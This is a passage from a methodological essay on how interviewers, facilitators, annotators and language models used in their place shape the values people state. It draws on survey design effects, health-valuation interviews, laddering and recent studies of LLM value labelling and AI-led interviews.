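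Interviewers can also distort the relationships between answers. If one interviewer's respondents tend to agree with everything and another's tend to disagree, any two questions will look more positively related than they are. Schwartz's circle of values depends on which values go together and which conflict, so this distortion could make opposed values, such as conformity and self-direction, look less opposed. Beullens and Loosveldt measured the relationship within each of 50 random pairs of questions before and after removing differences between interviewers. The average standardized coefficient barely changed in Finland, from 0.105 to 0.103, but fell from 0.123 to 0.077 in Kosovo.

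The design effect doesn't measure effects that all interviewers share. If people tell any interviewer they are more generous than they would say on paper, ρ can be zero even though the average reported generosity is too high. Survey researchers call this interviewer bias, as opposed to interviewer variance. A low ρ therefore shows that answers depend little on which interviewer asks, but people might still answer differently without an interviewer.

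### What random assignment adds

Interviewers usually work near their homes, which saves travel costs but makes ρ hard to interpret. If one interviewer covers a fishing village and another a university district, their respondents probably do have different values.

Randomly assigning interviewers to addresses removes this problem. It makes different interviewers' respondents alike on average, so any difference beyond chance must come from the interviewers. Survey researchers call this an interpenetrated design. It is rarely feasible for a whole country, since every interviewer would have to work everywhere. In three quarters of the countries that *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* examined, interviewers visited an average of 1.26 regions or fewer.

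A cheaper option is to randomize locally, with two or more interviewers sharing each area. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects*, used this kind of design in a survey about crime and found that interviewers accounted for more of the design effect than areas did. They found that interviewers could influence answers more when respondents had no firm answer in mind, as one would expect if people construct some of their answers on the spot. An earlier study by O'Muircheartaigh and Campanelli, which also used random assignment, found that interviewers and areas mattered about equally.

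Without random assignment, researchers can only adjust for differences they know about. When Beullens and Loosveldt adjusted for region and population density, the variance between interviewers fell by 14% to 46% in Finland, depending on the round, but by only 2% to 4% in Russia. So the high correlations probably don't just reflect differences between provinces. But a province contains many different neighbourhoods, and an interviewer may have worked in only one. The adjustment can also remove real interviewer effects, because interviewers from the same area may have had the same trainer or share local attitudes.

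Even when addresses are randomly assigned, interviewers may get different answers either because they influence what people say or because they recruit different people. To separate the two, a council could have one team recruit the residents and then randomly assign an interviewer to each person who has agreed to take part. If residents still gave safety a higher priority with one interviewer than with another, the interviewers probably influenced the answers.

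### Interviews about health

Health economists ask people how bad various states of health would be, and use the answers to compare the benefits of treatments. Some of the answers are logically inconsistent, which makes it easier to study the interviewers' influence. The answers express preferences between outcomes rather than values such as fairness, but people find the questions just as unfamiliar and rely heavily on the interviewer's explanation.

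The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes health on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, each with five levels of severity, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. In a time trade-off interview, the respondent compares ten years in one of these states with a shorter life in full health. If she finds seven healthy years just as good, the state has a value of 7/10 = 0.7. For a state she considers worse than death, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten years in that state, so values can go as low as −1. Answers are inconsistent if a respondent gives one state a higher value than another that is better on at least one dimension and worse on none.

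*Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states* (Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues, 2017) analysed interviews with 1,296 people in five Chinese cities. Of these people, 44% were inconsistent at least once and 74 were severely inconsistent. The interviewers were 20 students and researchers with a full day's training. One interviewer's odds of a severely inconsistent interview rather than a fully consistent one were 7.3 times those of a colleague with a typical record.

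That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 28. It is also probably exaggerated, because the worst of 20 interviewers tends to have been both bad and unlucky. The interviewers recruited people in places such as parks and shopping centres, and Yang and colleagues do not report random assignment. Still, a test of all the interviewers together also found significant differences between them.

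The odds of severe inconsistency roughly halved with every 20 or so interviews an interviewer had done. So even one interviewer can get different results early and late in a study, and a council that sent her to the villages first and the town later could mistake her improvement for a difference between villagers and townspeople.

In *Employing quality control and feedback to the EQ-5D-5L valuation protocol*, Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2016) report that they discarded their first 98 interviews in Indonesia and retrained the interviewers for a day. A quality-control tool had flagged 53% of those interviews as suspicious, and the team had wanted fewer than 40%. The tool flags an interview if the interviewer spent less than three minutes on a practice example about life in a wheelchair, skipped the explanation of states worse than death, or completed the main task in under five minutes.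 It also flags an interview if the respondent gave the worst possible state a value at least 0.5 above some other state. The next 168 interviews were better on all seven of the tool's indicators, although some of the improvement could have come from ordinary practice, since there was no comparison group without retraining.

This kind of monitoring has spread. In *An EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Vietnam*, researchers used the tool to reduce interviewer bias and had interviewers with flagged interviews watch colleagues at work. The plan for a Romanian study, *Measuring health-related quality of life in the general population and Roma communities*, went further and allowed interviewers to be removed if they did not improve after retraining.

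Most of these checks cover what the interviewer does, but the check on the worst state depends on the respondent's answers. An interviewer who knows that a strange answer will count against her has a reason to steer respondents away from it. The *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* study guarded against this by telling interviewers not to comment on illogical answers. Its interviewers also had two and a half days of training and ten test interviews before they started. Monitoring can make interviewers more alike, but if they all learn to steer respondents in the same direction, variance will fall and bias will rise.

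### Laddering

In laddering, an interviewer tries to get from a person's concrete preferences to their values by repeatedly asking why something matters. Market researchers developed the technique in the 1980s as part of means-end chain analysis, which treats products as means to personal goals. A typical ladder leads from a product feature to its consequences and then to a value.

Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, used laddering to find out how 31 Ugandan banana farmers chose where to get their planting material. Interviewers showed each farmer cards with three sources, such as a nursery, a neighbour and a government agency, and asked which two were more alike and why. The farmer then said which side of each contrast he preferred, and the interviewer asked why that mattered to him, then why that reason mattered, until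 he had nothing more to add. A hypothetical farmer might prefer plants he can inspect beforehand so that he can avoid diseased ones. Healthy plants would give him more to sell, and the income would help him pay school fees, which matter to him because he wants his children to be independent.

In this study the interviewers used the same nine sets of cards for everyone, which limited their influence. But they still had to judge when a farmer had reached a final reason. An interviewer who stopped one question earlier would have recorded school fees as the final reason, and an analyst might have called that education rather than independence. If a farmer gives two reasons, the interviewer has to follow up on both, and may pursue the more familiar one harder. Repeated "why" questions also press people to give increasingly abstract reasons, whether or not they had thought of them before.

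After the interviews, coders group similar answers so that analysts can combine ladders from different people. The usual advice is to make the groups broad enough to cover more than one respondent but not so broad that they lose too much meaning, which leaves a good deal to the coder's judgment. Kilwinger and van Dam showed that the results depend on whether coders keep "dark peel" and "light peel" separate or merge them into "peel color".

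The rule for combining ladders can also change the result. Suppose three farmers each link healthy plants to income in four different ladders, while eight farmers each link them once to food for the family. Income leads by 12 to 8 if analysts count links, but food leads by 8 to 3 if they count farmers. Analysts then leave links below a chosen cut-off out of the final diagram, so a cut-off of five would remove income if they counted farmers. Both ways of counting are common, and software packages differ in which one they use. Kilwinger and van Dam recommend counting farmers to study how people evaluate a product, and counting links to study why they value it.

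A missing link is also hard to interpret. If one group of farmers says low pesticide use saves money and protects health, while another mentions only money, the second group may care less about health, may not know about the risk, or may be organic farmers who don't think about pesticides at all. An interviewer could find out by asking about health directly, but she would then have suggested the value herself.

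Two researchers coded the farmers' answers independently and settled their differences by discussion, going back to the transcripts when necessary. Even close agreement before the discussion would not show whether the interviewers influenced the answers, because both coders read the same interviews. To test the whole technique, researchers would have to assign farmers to interviewers at random and have each coder work on transcripts from every interviewer. With five interviewers and 31 farmers, each interviewer would have only about six farmers, enough to detect only very large differences.

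### Facilitators

Facilitators can influence people in the same ways interviewers can, and in a few more. A facilitator decides who speaks next, how long to stay on a subject, and what to write on the whiteboard. If she writes "fairness" when someone complains about electricity prices, the group may spend the next half hour discussing fairness.

Participants also influence each other, which makes the facilitator's effect hard to measure. Other people can affect even a one-to-one interview. In the Indonesian study, a woman chose immediate death over a very bad state of health, then changed her answer when she saw that her little daughter was shocked. In a workshop with eight people, one confident participant may have more effect than the facilitator. If each facilitator runs only one group, researchers can't separate the facilitator's effect from that of the participants.

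None of the figures from surveys or health interviews measures how much of the variance in people's stated priorities is due to the facilitator, separately from the group, because they all come from one-on-one interviews. The workshop pilot by Ziegfeld and colleagues can't provide this estimate either, because it had only one facilitator and one group.

The design effect shows why both shares matter. Suppose four facilitators each run three groups of eight people, 96 people in all. If facilitators account for a share ρ₁ of the variance and groups for a further share ρ₂, the design effect for the average is

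1 + 23ρ₁ + 7ρ₂,

because each person shares a facilitator with 23 others and a group with 7 of them. With invented shares of 5% and 10%, it is 1 + 1.15 + 0.70 = 2.85, so the 96 participants would be worth about 34 independent ones. A council that held these workshops might think it had heard from nearly a hundred residents.

To estimate the shares, researchers could randomly assign participants to groups and groups to facilitators, with every facilitator running several groups. Participants would rank the values privately before and after the discussion. The rankings from before the discussion should differ between facilitators only by chance. If the rankings from afterward differed by more than that, the facilitators would have changed people's stated priorities. Four facilitators would be too few for a precise estimate, however many participants each had.

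### Does skilled probing find more?

Many interviewers would object that a fixed script gets consistent answers by preventing people from saying what they mean. If a farmer says he wants "good plants", a skilled interviewer will ask what makes a plant good, but an interviewer who has to move on to the next scripted question won't find out. On this view, interviewers can't learn anything worthwhile unless the answers depend to some extent on who is asking.

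There is good evidence that help from an interviewer can improve answers. In conversational interviewing, interviewers may use their own words to explain what a question means. Several studies have found that this reduces bias on complex questions compared with standardized interviewing, as West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) note in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*. They address the worry that this freedom might also increase the intra-interviewer correlation, which is the similarity among answers collected by the same interviewer.

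Health valuation gives a rough idea of what happens without an interviewer. In *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L*, 41% of people who did the task alone online failed to give the worst state the lowest value, compared with 12% of people with an interviewer. The online respondents also more often settled on an answer after three steps or fewer (16% of tasks against 4%). Different people took part online and face to face, so the interviewers may not explain all of the difference, but a gap of 29 percentage points in the first measure is hard to dismiss.

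Giving people a chance to reconsider also changes their answers. In a German trial reported in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population*, 100 respondents saw the health states in the order their answers implied and could remove any that looked wrong. Forty removed at least one. Everyone in that group got this chance as part of the procedure, but if interviewers decided for themselves when to ask "are you sure?", a respondent's final answer would depend partly on the interviewer.

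Whether flexible probing is worth the extra variance depends on how much a script biases the estimate. Suppose 1,000 people take part, each interviewer talks to 50 of them, and about half of the people care about some value. Suppose also that ρ, the correlation between answers given to the same interviewer, is 0.01 with the script and 0.05 with probing. The standard error of the estimated percentage is then 1.9 points with the script and 2.9 with probing. If the script makes the estimate 10 points too low and probing gets it right on average, the typical total error (the square root of squared bias plus variance) is 10.2 points for the script and 2.9 for probing. If the script makes the estimate only 2 points too low, its error is about 2.8 points, slightly less than the 2.9 for probing. The two methods have equal error when the script's bias is about 2.2 points.

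So the defenders of probing are right if scripts miss a lot, but the bias is usually unknown for values. Health economists know that a worse health state shouldn't get a higher value than a better one, and survey researchers can sometimes check factual answers against records, but no record shows how much a farmer cares about independence. When probing turns up a value that the script missed, the interviewer may have uncovered it or suggested it.

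Some answers that look like failures may express people's values. Several Indonesian respondents refused to choose immediate death because they believed that every word they said was like a prayer, and others would not give up any years of life, however bad the state of health. A skilled interviewer can make sure that such people understand the question. But if she keeps probing until they name a number of years, their answer will be more usable but may misrepresent what they believe.

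Researchers could test the defence of probing by randomly assigning people to a script or to one of several skilled interviewers who don't know what the others have found. If probing mostly uncovers values, the interviewers should find the same additional values about equally often. If one keeps finding independence and another keeps finding family, they are probably supplying some of those values themselves. A few months later, everyone could answer an open question on paper about what matters to them, with no interviewer present. If people wrote down values they had first mentioned under probing, that would be much stronger evidence that skilled interviewers uncover values, though some people might still be repeating an idea the interviewer gave them.

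## Does a language model in place of human operators remove the dependence?

Using a language model as the operator removes some sources of disagreement, but much of the dependence shifts to the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. One model with one prompt can process every comment in a consultation under the same rules, which no group of annotators has time to do. However, another model often finds different values in the same text, and the same model can too if the prompt changes.

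### One standard for every text

The case for using a model is strongest for annotation. In the test of Axies, each group of three people read a different 2% or so of the 59,461 Covid comments, whereas a model can read them all. A model doesn't become more practised partway through, as health interviewers do, and no comment gets an odd label because it went to an unusual annotator. Unlike with human annotators, researchers can also publish the model's name and the prompt so that others can repeat the work.

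Whether others can repeat a study depends on the model. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, point out that companies may update their online models without announcing it. The operator can then change partway through a study, which can make one part differ from another. They avoided this by running a small open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers.

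Replacing human operators with a language model may not remove the dependence, because a study with one model is like a survey with one interviewer. If the intra-interviewer correlation is 0.02, one interviewer's respondents provide no more information than 50 independent respondents would, however many people are interviewed. The same limit applies to a single model if results vary as much between the models researchers might have chosen as they do between interviewers.

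Researchers who call a model reliable may mean that it repeats its own answers, agrees with other models, or agrees with people. These claims need separate tests, because a model that labelled every comment "security" would always repeat its own answers but would rarely agree with other models or people.

### Twelve models and the same chats

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that infers people's values from their chat histories. The system splits each history into separate conversations wherever nobody wrote for two hours. A language model then rates how strongly the user demonstrated each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation, from 1 (acted against it) to 5, or gives no rating if the text contains no evidence. A weighted average of these ratings forms the user's profile for that friend or group. To choose a model for the system, the researchers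 had 12 models rate 245 conversations from four of their own group chats with friends.

When a model rated the conversations again with a different random seed, its old and new profiles had a cosine similarity of between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means that the ratings have the same proportions. Any two profiles made of middling ratings will score high. For example, if one profile gives five values 3.5 and the other five 2.5, and a second profile does the reverse, their cosine similarity is 0.95 even though they rank the values in opposite orders. Seven of the 12 models scored about 0.99 and were probably stable, but at the lowest score, 0.90, the ranking could have changed considerably.

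Different models' ratings of the same value in the same conversation differed by 0.84 points on average. Two raters who picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would differ by an average of 1.6 points, but if they picked only from 3, 4 and 5, they would differ by 0.89. It is therefore hard to tell whether the models agreed much more than chance without knowing how often they used each number.

The average also leaves out every case in which either model gave no rating. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so 245 conversations and ten values allow 161,700 comparisons. Koo and colleagues could use 53,389 of them, or a third. Unreadable output accounts for some of the rest, but models also differed in how much evidence they required before giving a rating. GPT-5-mini gave a rating in 45% of cases and Gemma 3 in 75%, although both almost always produced readable output. In more than a quarter of cases,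 one of these two models found evidence about a value where the other found none.

The models agreed better about overall priorities. When Koo and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over a whole chat, the rank correlation between two models' profiles was 0.81 on average. It was lowest, at 0.69, for the chat with only 24 conversations. The choice of model may therefore matter little to someone who has plenty of text and needs only a person's ranking of ten broad values. However, some of this agreement may have nothing to do with the texts, as with the annotators of social media posts, because the models may rate benevolence high and power low in any friendly chat.

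For privacy reasons, no outside annotators rated the conversations, so it is unknown whether two people would have differed by more than 0.84 points. Instead, 18 users said in which of two relationships they showed more of a given value. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The questions covered only the largest differences the system had found. The system used only Gemma 3, so another model might have done better or worse.

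The wording of the prompt affected the ratings a good deal. In early tests, 38% of Gemma 3's ratings were 1, compared with 3.4% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 had found no evidence either way in about 70% of the cases that Gemma 3 rated 1. Gemma 3 was apparently treating values that never came up as values the user rejected. Koo and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt explaining the difference, and the number of 1s fell from 767 to 359. Under the original prompt, the same people in the same chats would have appeared to reject values about twice as often.

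Even with the new prompt, 20% of Gemma 3's ratings were 1. Koo and colleagues looked at some of these and found them defensible. If someone puts off work, for example, Gemma 3 might count it as evidence against conformity, while GPT-5.2 would treat it as too little evidence to judge. Two careful people could also disagree about this. Choosing a model applies one interpretation to every conversation, usually without anyone noticing that the interpretation was open to dispute.

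Some choices that look arbitrary hardly affect the result, and rerunning the model is an easy way to check. When the researchers tried other time gaps for separating conversations, from half an hour to 12 hours, the average rating moved by less than 0.08 points, partly because most of the conversations stayed the same.

### Mistakes that models share

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 20 models and 12 people labelled the values expressed in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each model was asked which value each text expressed most clearly. Two people labelled each text, and they chose the same value for 62.4% of texts (kappa 0.582).

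To build the set, the researchers had one model label about 70,000 texts and a second model label 43,165 of them. The two models agreed on a value for 14,516 of those, about a third. For each value, the researchers kept 100 texts that the first model had scored especially high, and used the label both models agreed on as the reference, or correct, label.

This procedure makes the task easier because it excludes most texts on which the two models disagreed. Models would probably agree with each other less on ordinary comments, and so would people. The procedure also excludes texts whose value is obvious to people but not to models, so the set can't be used to estimate how common such texts are.

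People chose the reference label 78.1% of the time (a kappa of 0.756), which is more often than they agreed with each other. The gap is roughly what one would expect if people depart independently from a common reading, so it need not mean that the models were right and people were careless. If two people each pick the reference label independently with probability 0.781, both will pick it for 61% of texts, and both did for 61.1%. They agreed on some other value for only 1.3%. So on clear texts, a label that two models agree on is a decent guess at what a person would choose. This is weak evidence about the texts on which the two models disagreed.

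The 20 models chose the reference label 68.3% of the time on average. The best, Gemma 4, reached 85.9%, compared with 78.1% for people. Other models supplied the reference labels, so this doesn't show that Gemma 4 reads values better than people do. On the 611 texts where both people confirmed the reference label, the models' average rose only slightly, to 70.6%, so bad reference labels don't explain most of their errors.

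Eight confusions recurred across the models, most of them between values with similar motives. The models labelled 29.5% of texts about universalism (concern for everyone) as benevolence (kindness towards people close by), but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. They also tended to read tradition as conformity and conformity as security.

Models varied widely in how often they made these mistakes. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of stimulation texts as hedonism. Errors were not noticeably more similar within a model family than between families, so readers can't predict a model's errors if a researcher reports only that it was "a Qwen model".

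Confusions like these can change a ranking. Suppose 60 comments in a consultation express universalism and 20 express benevolence. If a model mislabels 29.5% of the universalism comments as benevolence and makes no other mistakes, universalism still leads by 42 to 38. At Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's rate, benevolence leads by 68 to 12. Running that model again would produce much the same ranking, and readers might mistake that consistency for accuracy.

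Pooling models, like pooling annotators, doesn't remove the mistakes they share. At least half of the models made the same mistake on 62 of the 1,000 texts, including 23 universalism texts that they labelled benevolence. A majority vote would get most of the 62 wrong, however many similar models it included.

Better prompts might help. Chetvergov and colleagues tried only one, which gave the models the names of the ten values without the definitions and examples the people had. But the three models in Zhao and colleagues' study had detailed definitions and still agreed poorly.

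### Checking values that a model has named

With a fixed list, researchers can at least count how often a model and a person choose the same label. That is harder when the model also writes the list. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) examined 700,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in February 2025. A Claude model picked out the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Another Claude model read each of these and named the values the user had expressed, in one to four words each. It found 2,483 different human values, most commonly authenticity, efficiency and clarity. The researchers were mainly interested in Claude's own values, of which the model found 3,307.

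The prompt for human values covered only values that users stated explicitly. For example, if someone planning a family reunion wrote that she wanted it to strengthen family bonds and mentioned that one venue cost more, the model was supposed to name "family bonds" but not infer that she cared about including poorer relatives. The prompt for Claude's values also covered values implied by how Claude framed an answer. The model found human values in 45% of the conversations and Claude's in almost 99%. Part of this gap must come from the instructions, though users and chatbots also talk differently.

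Six reviewers checked the results on 80 other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback. They thought of the values they would have named, then judged whether the model's answer covered these without reading too much or too little into the text. They accepted 93.8% of the answers about human values, give or take 5.6 percentage points, and 98.8% of the answers about Claude's values.

The check shows that a reader could usually accept the model's answers, but not that the reader or another model would have given the same ones. For the family reunion, a reviewer might accept "family bonds", "togetherness" or "inclusion", so three models that each gave a different one of these would all pass. Seeing an answer may also make it more convincing. If the 80 conversations resembled the main sample, the model's answer was "none" for over half of them, and "none" is easier to accept than a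 list.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between the reviewers. They also acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own conversations, though it may also understand them better. Researchers could investigate this by running several companies' models on a public collection of chats, and by having reviewers list the values they find before seeing any model's list.

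*AI and My Values* (2026) instead compares a model's estimates with people's own answers to a values questionnaire. The model based its estimates on each person's conversations with a chatbot. On a six-point scale, the estimates matched the person's answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time, compared with about 17% and 44% for random answers. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual answers was about 0.58. This test is more demanding than asking a reviewer to approve the model's answers, because the person doesn't see those answers first. But it also penalises the model for values that never came up in the chats, which no annotator could have judged from the same text.

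### Models that ask the questions

Models can also interview people instead of reading what they have already written. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduced Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot helps people write down a value. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4 then asked the participant what the chatbot should consider.

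Many people answer such a question with a slogan or a rule. GPT-4 was instructed to ask what good the rule protects, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. The aim was to find out what the person pays attention to when making a choice, leaving out anything that matters only as a means to something else. GPT-4 wrote the result up as a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, and the participant could edit the card until satisfied.

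To decide which values should guide an AI system, the researchers asked people to compare pairs of values. GPT-4 wrote stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting moral graph, based on answers from 500 Americans, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

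Of these participants, 97% arrived at a values card and 89.1% felt well represented. That is encouraging, but someone can feel well represented by more than one card. Suppose a woman starts by saying that the girl should obey her church. GPT-4 might lead her to a card about talking to people with more life experience, while a model with different instructions might write one about loyalty to one's community, and she might endorse either. GPT-4's instructions draw on the philosopher Charles Taylor's account of values, so the researchers' theory helped determine what could go on a card.

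The stories give the model even more influence, because the prompt asked GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the method open to bias from the model, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple test would show half the participants a story about moving from value A to value B and the other half a story about moving from B to A. If most people in both halves thought the character had become wiser, the arrow's direction would depend on which story GPT-4 wrote.

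AI interviews have since spread to other subjects. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to a text chat about asking for academic help, either with one of two trained human interviewers or with an AI system. The humans and the AI followed the same guide. The AI system asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text per interview. Answers in both groups were almost always on topic and about equally specific, though with so few students the study can't rule out a difference in specificity of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

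These results concern the quality of the answers, but two interviewers can both get detailed, relevant answers and still lead people to emphasise different things. *MimiTalk* (2025) found different themes in interviews led by people and by AI. The human-led interviews brought out differences between disciplines in how researchers saw AI, while the AI-led ones had a more uniform structure. But this was a comparison of cases rather than a randomised experiment, so something other than the interviewer may explain the difference.

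*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) provides more direct evidence that talking to a model can change the values people state. In the experiment, 200 adults read about someone's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a values questionnaire. Before writing, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and others read a fixed text compiled from the three models' output. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus. The models served as thinking partners, and a model used as an interviewer would presumably offer fewer opinions. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a chatbot only records what people already think.

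Using the same prompt in every interview doesn't guarantee that every person gets the same treatment. The bot in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) had instructions to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns with questions had several parts. On the first day of Guven and colleagues' study, their system repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview. They discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system, which in effect replaced the interviewer.

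Researchers have started to vary the AI interviewer. Guven and colleagues mention that Geiecke and Jaravel added two Llama models to a study that had used GPT-4o. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) varies the prompt in a German survey experiment. Some participants got an interviewer with a short prompt, and others got one whose prompt also contained principles of good interviewing. Each version came in text and audio. Designs like these can test whether the values people state depend on the operator, if researchers compare those values as well as how the interviews went.

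### A minimal test

A test for annotation could use 300 comments from one consultation and a fixed list of values. Five models would label them with each of four prompts, twice, which makes 40 sets of labels. Different people should write the prompts, knowing the aim and the list but not each other's wording, because four prompts by one author may differ less than those of future users. Ten human annotators would label the same comments, also twice. Researchers would then compare pairs of label sets:

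| What is compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, run twice | The model's inconsistency |
| Same model, different prompts | Dependence on the prompt |
| Different models, same prompt | Dependence on the model |
| Different models and prompts | Dependence on the whole set-up |
| The same person, two weeks apart | A person's inconsistency |
| Two people | Dependence on the human annotator |
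| A person and a model | Agreement with people |

If two ministries would each choose their own model and write their own prompt, the relevant comparison is between how much two people differ and how much two whole set-ups differ. Suppose the share of comments marked as fairness typically differs by 10 percentage points between two people, by 6 between two set-ups, and by 1 between two runs of the same model. Using a model would then reduce the dependence on the operator by about 40%. A study that only ran one model twice would measure just the 1-point difference, making it seem that the dependence had almost disappeared.

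Every model needs to run with every prompt, because a prompt may affect one model more than another. Suppose model A finds fairness in 30% of comments with a short prompt and 20% with a long one, while model B finds it in 18% and 19%. Testing only the long prompt would suggest that the choice of model hardly matters, but with the short prompt the models differ by 12 points.

To be fair to people, researchers should compare the models with averages of six annotators if a council would otherwise hire six.

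For interviews, researchers could randomly assign 600 people to the 12 combinations of four models and three prompts, with 50 people in each, and assign a few hundred more to several human interviewers. The same coders would list the values in every transcript without knowing who had asked the questions. If about half of the people mention some value, the share measured for a single combination would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. But each prompt would be used with 200 people, so the difference between two prompts would have a standard error of 5 points, which is small enough to detect a large effect.

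Simulated participants would be cheaper, since one model could play the residents while others interviewed them, but a test with them could miss the influence of an interviewer that presses people too hard. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares simulated and real interviews. Simulated participants tended to say openly that a question made them uncomfortable, and the interviewer moved on. Real people were more likely to answer and complain in the survey afterwards, so the interviewer kept probing.

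## What do agreement and disagreement between operators show?

When operators agree, others like them would probably get the same result, but that result can still be wrong. Disagreement may come from careless work or unclear instructions, which researchers should fix, or from real differences in how people read a text, which some researchers think they should keep.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

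Researchers have no answer key for what citizens value, so they check whether different operators get the same result instead of counting each operator's mistakes. In *Inter-annotator Agreement*, Artstein (2017) explains that results can't be expected to be correct unless the process is reliable, though reliability doesn't guarantee that they are.

Suppose two equally good analysts each score how much residents care about safety. Let *r* be the correlation between an analyst's scores and how much the residents really care. Let *e* be the correlation between the analysts' errors, where an error is the part of a score that has nothing to do with the truth. Then the correlation between the two sets of scores is

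ρ = *r*² + (1 − *r*²)*e*.

If the analysts make unrelated errors, *e* is 0, and an agreement of ρ = 0.8 means that each analyst's scores correlate with the truth at *r* = √0.8, or 0.89. But if *e* is 0.6, the same agreement means that *r* is only 0.71, and if *e* is 0.8, *r* is zero. We can't calculate *e* from the analysts' scores alone, because measuring their errors requires knowing the truth. Low agreement is easier to interpret. If ρ is 0.2, *r* is at most 0.45, unless the analysts' errors tend to go in opposite directions.

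People who share a background can make the same errors. Artstein describes a study in which people read phrases such as "possible early pneumonia" in medical records and estimated how likely the writer thought the disease was. Readers with medical training gave higher estimates than readers without it. Doctors wrote the records for other doctors, so the trained readers were probably closer to what the writers meant. A team with no medical training could have agreed closely on estimates that were too low. Similarly, annotators who have never run a business might all misread café owners' comments on a lockdown.

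Instructions can have the same effect. Suppose annotators are instructed to mark fairness whenever someone complains about prices. If a pensioner writes that she can't afford another increase, annotators who follow the instruction will all mark fairness, although she may be worried about her own security.

High overall agreement can also hide a part of the task on which operators hardly agree. Artstein and his colleagues had four annotators rate how coherent a computer character's replies were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 overall and about the same for replies in which the character tried to answer the question, but only 0.10 for replies in which it dodged the question. The overall figure was high because annotators could easily tell good answers from evasions, even though they couldn't reliably tell one evasion from another. Annotators of an energy consultation might likewise agree on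 which comments are about landscape and which are about money, but disagree about which of the money comments express fairness.

### Five colleagues and 699 statements

*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) examines how language models respond, in different languages, to 699 statements on immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy, taken from sources such as governments, advocacy groups and news agencies. Five of the researchers labelled the statements. All five worked in academic or technical research, were white and aged 25 to 45, and lived in the US, the UK or the EU.

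Each annotator first labelled 50 statements with whatever values seemed relevant, and the group used these labels to agree on a common list of values. They then worked alone, with three annotators for each statement, and flagged about 15% of statements for discussion. After a meeting, they wrote definitions and revised their labels. They still disagreed about 156 of the 699 statements, so all three annotators had chosen the same labels for the other 543, or 78%. After they discussed the 156, their labels were identical for 638 statements. Pistilli and colleagues give this as 93.72%, but 638 out of 699 is 91.3%.

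The annotators therefore settled 95 of the 156 disagreements in their last discussion. They had already talked before they reached 78% agreement, so neither that figure nor the 91% estimates how often a new annotator would agree with the group.

Most of the disagreements the group describes came from unclear labeling rules. For a statement about fighting new anti-LGBT laws, two annotators chose only "anti-discrimination", while a third added "sexuality equality" and "gender inclusivity". The third read the statement much as the others did but applied every relevant label, whereas some annotators applied only labels that matched particular words. The group decided to include every relevant label. The narrower rule would have produced equally close agreement but different findings about which values the statements express.

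The group also limited what it could find by taking its definitions of values from human rights documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One statement, from the far-right German party AfD, calls for an end to the legal and social privileges of Turkish citizens in Germany. A supporter of the party might say that this expresses equal treatment or loyalty to one's country, a reading that five annotators who start from human rights might all miss. Pistilli and colleagues did ask a representative of the LGBTQI community to review a sample of the statements and labels. An outside review like this is more likely to catch a shared mistake than another discussion among the same five people.

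### Checking labels against people's own values

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared value labels with people's responses and self-reported values, rather than with another annotator's opinion. They took 20 random items from each of two datasets that use Schwartz's values. Human annotators had labelled ValueNet, and a language model had labelled FULCRA. Forty people responded to each item and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. For ValueNet, participants said whether they would do or say what the item described. For FULCRA, they rated how likely they would be to respond as "Bob" did in a conversation with an AI system.

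If an item's label is right, people who hold that value should be more likely to act or talk as the item describes. Han and colleagues looked for correlations above 0.3 that were significant at the 5% level. In ValueNet, 9 of the 20 items had such a correlation with at least one value, but only one had it with the value on its label. In FULCRA, 11 items had such a correlation with at least one value, and 2 had it with the value on their label. One ValueNet item, about buying someone gifts from Amazon Prime, was labelled universalism, but people who cared more about universalism were less likely to say they would do it.

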